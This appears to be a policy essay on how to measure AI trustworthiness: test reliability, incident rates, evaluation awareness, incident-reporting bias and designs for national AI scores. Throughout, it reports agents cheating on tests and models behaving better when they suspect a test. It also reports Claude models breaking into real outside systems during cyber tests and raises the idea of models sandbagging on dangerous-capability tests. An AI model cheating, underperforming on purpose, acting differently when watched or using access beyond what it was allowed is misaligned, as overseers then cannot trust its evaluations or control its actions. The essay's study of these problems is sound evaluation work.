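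The 99 percent figure is an extrapolation. It would be hard to measure directly because, on a set of 100 tasks, one task with a faulty answer key would account for the only failure allowed. Cheating also distorts the results, and AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate is also a poor measure of conduct, since an agent can finish the job on time by deleting someone else's files.

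Outside tests also vary in how independent they are. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the conclusions, but an auditor who lets the client edit the report is less independent than one who doesn't. METR at least disclosed the terms at the top of the page, and it has since published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

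### Grades

Officials who prefer a grade to percentages could use AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, launched in December 2024. It tests a model with about 12,000 hidden prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. AI evaluators then identify which answers break the rules, and the model gets one of five grades. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of answers break the rules, and no model earned it at launch. The middle grades depend on how the model compares with small open-weight reference models.

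Hidden prompts and a fixed definition of each hazard make AILuminate harder to game than most tests. But a model that refused every request would earn an "Excellent" grade, so a government that rewarded the grade would also need to measure usefulness. The original test mainly covers ordinary single requests, so it doesn't show how an agent behaves over a hundred steps or how a model responds to someone who keeps trying to get a harmful answer.

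The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, including their published safety plans and their protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D on preparing for AI far more capable than people.

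Company grades cover things that no test of a model could, such as whether staff can safely report a problem. But they depend on experts' opinions, and it is easier to write a policy than to follow it. Companies that publish more also give the experts more to praise or criticise. The index is most useful as a list of questions that a buyer or regulator should ask.

### Crashes per mile

Unlike a test, which predicts how a model will behave, an incident rate measures what happened in use. The best-known example in AI comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, Fortune reported in November.

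Waymo did the analysis itself, but the measure has several strengths. An injury crash is a fairly clear event, the company knows how far its cars have driven, and the rate can be compared with that of human drivers on similar roads. It's also hard to improve the rate except by hurting fewer people, although a company could choose easier roads, so the comparison has to match the conditions.

Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but language models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Completed tasks or hours of agent work would be better units than tokens, because rereading the same text inflates the token count. Even then, the choice of what to include can change the measured rate enormously, as the break-ins of 2026 show.

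A configuration error connected cybersecurity tests to the internet that year, and Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents and two searches of the company's records. In a separate case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs.

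| Incidents | Searched or tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 9 | 43 runs of one AISI evaluation | 1 in 5 |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 481 million records included a lot of work in which the model had no chance to reach an outside system. The 43 runs used one model, without its usual cyber safeguards, on a task that called for hacking. With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. A bank can't use any of these rates to estimate how often an agent will misbehave while reconciling accounts. It would need a count of incidents among similar jobs.

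### What counting can't rule out

A model that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests without a failure. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3 percent after 100 tests and 0.03 percent after 10,000.

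Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this rule to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Waymo's analysis covers almost exactly that distance, so after more than a decade of development, even a record with no deaths would have been only just enough to show this. Waymo can say much more about injuries because they are far more common.

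The worst harms from AI should be much rarer than fatal crashes. Showing that a model gives decisive help with a biological weapon in no more than one request per billion would take three billion tests without a failure. But OpenRouter's customers made roughly 2.3 billion agent requests in the last week of November, judging by its token total and the average request length in October, so a one-in-a-billion failure would still happen about twice a week on that platform alone.

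A leading lab could afford to run three billion tests, which would cost about 31 million dollars at the average length and price of agent requests on OpenRouter. Choosing the tests is harder, because nobody knows what the dangerous requests will look like. Three billion harmless questions about cooking wouldn't show how a model handles dangerous requests, and an attacker looks for whatever case the testers left out.

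Evidence that a model won't cause a disaster has to come partly from how the system works. Testers can check whether the model has the dangerous skill, since a model that can't design a virus won't do so however often people ask. They can also test each barrier separately. If a harmful request has to get past three independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand times, all three will fail together once in a billion, and a few thousand trials of each barrier would be roughly enough to check its failure rate. This estimate depends on the barriers being independent, and they may not be, because one clever jailbreak may defeat both the model's training and its filter.

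### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but that assumption is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an earlier figure of about 29 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, but that figure came from Anthropic's tests, so the two don't establish a trend.

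Anthropic's own figures are easier to compare. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes them from the company's system card, the report it publishes with each model. Investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company doesn't estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

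The effect could be large. If a model suspects a test in a fraction a of cases, misbehaves at rate c when it does and at rate d when it doesn't, the testers will measure:

a × c + (1 − a) × d

If a model suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the rest, its measured rate of misbehavior is 1.4 percent. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave about seven times as often with customers.

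peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the difference directly. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one sentence at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, covers one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. It is still the right kind of experiment, and a cheap one for a lab to repeat at scale.

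The same post helps explain why two cheating tests can disagree. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, but Gray Swan's test found that the two models cheated about equally often. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 has mostly got better at recognising one kind of trap, since it exploited other weaknesses about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

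Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems, worries most about a model that can both recognise a test and deceive. Such a model could behave well until its release, and a more capable one would be better at hiding that it had noticed the test. But a model that suspects a test can also behave worse, because it has less reason to be careful if it thinks nothing is real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic described, Claude was told that it was in a simulation, and the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that they were not and acted recklessly.

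Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the AISI incident. The reason matters, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. A buyer who sees only the final score can't settle this if two expert teams with access to the records can't.

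Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or build them from records of real work. They can also publish two rates, one with a hint that the situation is a test and one without, and treat a large gap as a failure in itself. The Institute for Security and Technology wants to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. That would put more weight on incident counts, which have their own serious bias.

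### Who reports the incidents

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and publishes it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share published

Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year, finds 80 percent of them and publishes all that it finds. Another lab has 40, finds 10 percent and publishes half of those. The careful lab reports 8 and the careless one reports 2, so anyone who ranks them by how few incidents they report will prefer the lab that had four times as many.

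Anthropic's searches in 2026 show that the number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches, since a company that never searched would have reported none. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in records that its first search had missed and that it was preparing to share with METR. It then ran a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million records selected by an initial scan and found nothing else of similar severity.

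Disclosure also had drawbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of uncertainty after the incidents. That was an honest reading of the evidence, but it made the company's products look worse than those of a rival whose estimate stayed at "very low". AISI reported its own incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

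Collections of user reports have a similar bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. The site describes these reports as unverified. They are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents did. A popular agent will collect more complaints than an obscure one that fails more often.

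Some of this bias can be corrected. A lab could publish what it found, how many records it searched, and how it searched them. An outside auditor could plant a few known incidents in the records and see what share of them the search recovers. If the search finds 8 of 10 planted incidents and 4 real ones, there are probably about 5 real incidents in total.

Aviation has dealt with the incentive problem for half a century. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators gave up some punishments and in exchange learned about mistakes they would otherwise never have heard of. A similar rule for AI labs would have to exclude deliberate misconduct and cases where somebody was badly hurt. It would work only if failing to report an incident carried a larger penalty than the incident did.

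## National measures that would reward trustworthy capability

Tests of cheating and hallucination describe one model at a time, but officials want a figure for a whole country. Several organisations already publish national AI rankings. Most rankings are based on how much AI a country builds, how many of its people use it, or what rules its government has written, and they show little about how often the AI fails.

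### What the existing rankings count

Stanford University's ranking, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), combines dozens of indicators into one score, covering research, economic strength, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. In the previous edition, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a panel of experts chose the weights for 42 indicators in eight groups. The default weights reflect the team's judgement, and users can change them in Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*.

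Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which covers implementation, innovation and investment, also puts the United States first and China second. SecurityInformed explains that Tortoise scores a country's AI capacity both in total and relative to its population and economy. The relative scores help small countries, and Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* reports that Singapore came third in the 2025 edition.

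Microsoft measures diffusion, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The world figure rose from 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8 percent in the second, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, probably by mistake, since that is the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United States ranked 21st in both quarters. Its share rose from 31.3 to 33.0 percent, despite the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

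Diffusion is much harder to inflate than a token count, because a person who runs twenty agents all night still counts once. But a brief visit to a chatbot may count as much as daily use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft applies its activity threshold to everything it tracks, not specifically to time spent with AI. Coverage is also weak in parts of China, so the figures are a poor guide to the US-China contest, which interests Washington most. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Diffusion Technical Report* that diffusion correlates strongly with GDP, so it partly measures how rich a country is.

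Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion article, uses a different formula that puts China first. It sets out to rank countries by how far AI has moved out of data centres and into factories, ports and hospitals. China scores 96.0 points, followed by South Korea and Sweden, and the United States is not in the top eight.

Other indices cover governance. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption from those of governance, ethics and democratic values, and finds a few that cover both. The Global Index on Responsible AI is the largest recent governance index. More than 150 researchers gathered over 100,000 data points for its second edition, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, which launched it in July 2026. The centre's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster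 Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that across 135 countries, laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and tools needed to enforce them. Rewarding governments for the number of AI laws they pass could therefore overlook weak enforcement.

If a software update made a country's most popular agent start deleting customers' files, most of these scores would barely change. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which assesses governance in 40 countries, comes closer than most to capturing such a failure because its evidence includes risk exposure. But to the extent that it relies on reported incidents, it will favour countries that don't look for incidents.

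### Four possible replacements

A government that wanted to reward trustworthy capability could use one of four measures, each of which needs different data.

| Measure | Data needed | Who could collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spend share | Payments for tokens, by model | Tax and statistics offices |
| Assured share | Tokens by model, and test results | Hosting companies and independent testers |
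| Best capability below a hazard limit | Ability and hazard scores for each leading model | Government testing institutes |
| Time to repair | Dates when flaws became known and when users fixed them | Cybersecurity agencies |

Spend share counts money instead of tokens, which makes padding expensive and gives less weight to agents that reread their own notes. OpenRouter reports that in November 2026, agentic keys sent 79 percent of the tokens on its platform but accounted for 54 percent of the spending.

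A ministry could still raise the figure with public money. Suppose customers worldwide spend 100 billion dollars a year on tokens, 40 billion of it on one country's models. If that country's ministries then pay 5 billion dollars for tokens worth 1 billion, its share rises from 40 to 43 percent. A lab could also raise the figure by investing in a start-up that spends the money on the lab's tokens. Statisticians could exclude both government purchases and sales between companies with shared owners, but this would also exclude some real use.

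Even when reported honestly, spend share rewards only what buyers care about. It measures economic value better than token share does, but it is not much better as a measure of safety, because a fraudster's payment counts as much as a hospital's.

### Assured share

Assured share is the fraction of tokens served by models that have passed a stated independent evaluation:

A = Σ n(m) × q(m) ÷ Σ n(m)

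Here n(m) is the number of tokens that model m serves, and q(m) is 1 if the model has passed and 0 if it hasn't. A model that hasn't passed adds nothing to the top of the fraction, however many tokens it serves.

The result depends on whether the denominator is the country's tokens or the world's. Suppose a country's models serve 100 trillion tokens a day, 60 trillion of them from models that have passed, and the world uses 500 trillion. The result is 60% if the denominator is the country's tokens and 12% if it is the world's.

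| What happens | Share of the country's own tokens | Share of the world's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 12% |
| Labs withdraw the models that failed | 100% | 13% |
| Customers move the failed models to private machines that nobody counts | 100% | 13% |
| Approved agents add 60 trillion idle tokens | 75% | 21% |

The two middle rows are identical, although only withdrawing the models makes anyone safer. The easiest way for a ministry to improve the figure is to move risky use out of the official count, and open-weight models help it do so. The last row shows that assured share is still a volume target, because padding raises it if an approved model generates the extra tokens.

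A lab could also repeat the test until its model passes by chance. Suppose a model passes if it cheats in no more than 5 of 100 runs. A model that cheats 8 percent of the time on average has an 18 percent chance of passing. If the lab can go to five certifiers and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 63 percent. To prevent this, the certifiers would have to register every attempt before it starts and publish all the results.

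The certifier's tools also matter, since an automated monitor like UK AISI's can miss some cheating. If a certifier's monitor misses 30 percent of cases, a model that cheats in 6 percent of runs will score 4.2 percent and pass.

Weak certifiers are probably the greatest danger, because labs that pay for their own tests will tend to choose lenient testers. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, a central fund paid some of the auditors, and the factories could not choose them. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. A similar fund could pay AI testers, who may otherwise work closely with the companies they judge. Faisal reports that Gray Swan is developing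 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. That may be a sensible way to get expertise, but it would be a poor arrangement for a body whose ratings decided a country's score.

Finally, certifiers need to decide exactly what they are certifying. Agarwal (2026), an independent audit of Kimi K3, compared two versions of the service. One ran on the developer's own machines, with step-by-step reasoning and a filter switched on. The other ran the published weights on another company's machines, with both switched off. The results differed enough that Agarwal called single scores "not stable enough for policy use". Because the versions differed in three ways, the audit can't show which difference mattered most. But it makes a good case for certifying a service, including its host and settings, rather than just a model's name, especially since OpenRouter alone now passes requests to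 131 providers.

### Trying it on real data

Little data exists for calculating a real assured share. Stanford HAI notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that their transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Gray Swan had tested 20 models for cheating by early December 2026, while about 1.8 new models a day went live on OpenRouter during the year.

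Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest match between the two data sets. It handled about 6.7 trillion of OpenRouter's 250 trillion tokens in the last week of November and cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. With a limit of 5 percent, it would pass and add 2.7 percentage points to OpenRouter's assured share. But the margin of error on its cheating rate extends up to 7.8 percent, so a certifier who wanted to be confident that the true rate was below 5 percent would have to fail it, and it would add nothing.

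Most of the other popular models have no obvious match among the tested models. Gray Swan's newest results include GPT-6.2 Astra and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, while OpenRouter's customers mostly used GPT-6 Luna and Nemotron 3 Ultra. All four open-weight models in the cheating test exceeded the limit. If every other open-weight model failed too and every closed model passed, the assured share would be 22 percent, since closed models handled 22 percent of tokens that week. The share could be higher if any untested open-weight model passed.

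This calculation proves very little about which country's AI is safer. Gray Swan writes scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat, so a rate of 4.1 percent doesn't mean that one ordinary job in 25 goes wrong. The test also leaves out weapons, hallucination and other risks a government might worry about. The calculation does show that the range of possible starting values is too wide for anyone to set a sensible target for assured share yet.

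### The best model below a hazard limit

Another approach ignores volume altogether. A country's score is the ability of the best model that its people can use, as long as that model's hazard rate is below a fixed limit H:

D = highest ability among available models with hazard ≤ H

Suppose a country's strongest model scores 90 for ability but cheats in 12 percent of runs, and its second model scores 70 and cheats in 3 percent. If the measure counts only models that cheat in at most 5 percent of runs, the country scores 70. Training a stronger model that cheats as often as the first adds nothing, but bringing the first model's cheating within the limit raises the score to 90. This gives the lab that built it a direct reason to work on its safety, which a token target doesn't do.

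The score can also count imported models. Singapore can use American or Chinese models, so its score would rise when either country made a better and safer one. Unlike market shares, every country's score can rise at once.

CAISI and UK AISI could collect much of the data, since their joint work on Kimi K3 already covered its cyber capabilities and safeguards. They would need to test hosted models with filters on, as customers get them, and open-weight models with safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

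Choosing the limit is difficult. On Gray Swan's cheating test, a limit of 10 percent admits leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A limit of 5 percent excludes Google's Gemini 4 models, and a limit of 2 percent excludes Anthropic's as well. If a government also wanted hallucination rates below 20 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models would all fail one test or the other.

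A ministry could exploit this by choosing the hazard on which its own labs do best. Google's newest models cheat more than those of its main American rivals, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns (designs that manipulate users). It would pass a 20 percent limit on the first two and fail on the third. A lab could also game the measure by training a model to do badly on purpose when it recognises a test for dangerous skills.

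### How long repairs take

The last candidate measures how well a country copes when models do help attackers. It could be the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its repair on, say, 90 percent of affected systems. This would reward the unglamorous work of updating computers in hospitals and water plants, which protects people whichever country's model an attacker uses.

Cybersecurity agencies already have some of the data. The American agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are exploiting and gives federal agencies deadlines to fix them. Internet scans can also show which public servers still run old software, though they miss most machines inside a private network.

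The choice of average makes a large difference. If 90 percent of hospitals repair a flaw in 3 days and the rest take a year, the median is 3 days and the mean is 39. Neither shows that a tenth of hospitals are still exposed after a month, which is the figure an attacker would care about. A ministry could make any of these figures look better by starting the clock late, counting only fixed flaws, or discouraging researchers from disclosing flaws.

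Countries should count flaws in AI models separately and measure how long repairs take. The owner of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak for all its customers at once, but each user of a downloaded model has to install the new version, which an attacker won't do. Repair time therefore reflects a disadvantage of open weights that token counts don't measure.

### Adding, multiplying or setting a minimum

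A government that wants both use and safety has to decide how to combine them. The countries and scores below are invented. Each volume score compares a country's tokens with a fixed amount, so it can exceed 100.

| Country | Volume | Safety | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 100 | 30 | **65** | 55 | 30 |
| Midland | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | **60** | 45 |
| Southland | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | **56** |

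The average adds the two scores and divides by two, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The two rules put different countries first, although the facts are the same.

The rules also give Northland different incentives. If it doubles its volume and leaves safety at 30, its average rises to 115 and its geometric mean to 77, so it leads on both. If it doubles volume and halves safety, its average still rises to 107.5 and its geometric mean doesn't change. Only the lowest-score rule prevents higher volume from making up for poor safety. Under that rule, Northland's score stays at 30 in the first case and falls to 15 in the second.

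The United Nations Development Programme faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines scores for health, education and income. It used the ordinary average until 2010, then switched to the geometric mean so that a high score in one area would make up less for a low score in another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 under the old rule and 0.62 under the new one.

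The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out a troubling side effect of the new formula, which made an extra year of life worth far less income in a poor country than in a rich one. The same thing happens with volume and safety. For Northland, one more point of safety is worth about 3.3 points of volume. For a country with a volume of 20 and a safety score of 60, it is worth only a third of a point. These exchange rates result from multiplying the two scores, and few officials would choose them deliberately.

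One problem with taking the lowest score is that the ranking depends on how the statisticians scale each score. If they double every country's safety score, the lowest scores become 60 for Northland, 80 for Midland and 56 for Southland, and Southland falls from first place to last. The order under the geometric mean doesn't change. The lowest score is also very sensitive to error. If a country truly deserves 60 on each of five measures and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, its lowest score will be about 48 on average, and a ministry could raise that figure by measuring fewer things.

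A fixed floor in ordinary units avoids most of this. For example, a country's tokens might count only if the model that produced them cheats in fewer than 5 percent of runs and its filters stop a stated proportion of attacks. No number of tokens makes up for missing the floor, so nobody has to decide how many tokens a point of safety is worth. But somebody still has to choose the floor, and a lab that has met it gains nothing from improving safety further. A floor on the rate of harm also doesn't limit total harm, which can grow with use.

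### What car ratings got right

Crash ratings are an encouraging precedent. In 1997, Euro NCAP, which tests cars sold in Europe, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults. Sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making the car. Euro NCAP now rates protection for adults, children and people outside the car, along with safety technology. Each star rating requires a minimum score in every area, so excellent protection for the driver can't make up for poor protection for pedestrians.

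The testers also keep raising their standards. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, with much the same design. An AI certificate would need to expire much sooner, because attackers can find new jailbreaks within weeks.

Car makers did learn to build for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good results on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then added a passenger-side rating. AI testers could similarly hold back some kinds of attack and rotate them into the public score each year. The institute's funding also helps, because insurers lose money when people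 get hurt. Few AI testers have a sponsor with such a direct interest in finding faults.

A car must meet legal safety standards before it can go on sale in Europe, even if it has a five-star safety rating. The ratings are separate from this legal minimum, and buyers can use them as they like to compare the cars that meet it.

### Value judgements, incumbents and dashboards

Any combined score depends on judgments about what matters, which the score alone doesn't show. In the invented example, Northland has the highest weighted average when safety counts for less than 57 percent of the total. Midland leads between 57 and 69 percent, and Southland leads above that. A minister announcing that the country ranked first would rarely mention the weight. Choosing weights gets harder with more measures, because the measures can conflict. Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in privacy reduced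 fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and finds no framework for settling such trade-offs. Publishing the weights, as Stanford does for its ranking, lets others check how much the result depends on them, but the weights may still be wrong.

A second objection is that certification protects the largest companies. If an evaluation costs 2 million dollars, a lab with a billion dollars in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on it, while a lab with 5 million would spend 40 percent. Large labs can also afford to send staff to the committees that write the tests. Public funding would remove much of the cost. Testers could also start with the most popular models, since nine models handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 16 November. Exempting less popular models would make sense for ordinary errors, which matter in proportion to use, but would be unsafe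 for help with weapons, where one customer of an obscure model could be enough to cause serious harm.

The most persuasive objection is that a government doesn't need a single score. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and use. Its later report, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), states that no single metric is perfect and that Microsoft expects to add more. A ministry could publish spend share, hazard rates and repair times side by side, with no bonus attached to any of them. If spending rose while hazard rates got worse, everyone would see both changes, whereas a composite might not move. Without bonuses, people would also have less reason to game the figures.

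With a set of indicators, officials can quote whichever one makes their country look best. If five equally good countries competed on ten unrelated measures and luck decided who led each, any one country would have an 89 percent chance of leading at least one. A government could guard against this by having an independent statistics office set the list in advance and publish every figure on the same day.
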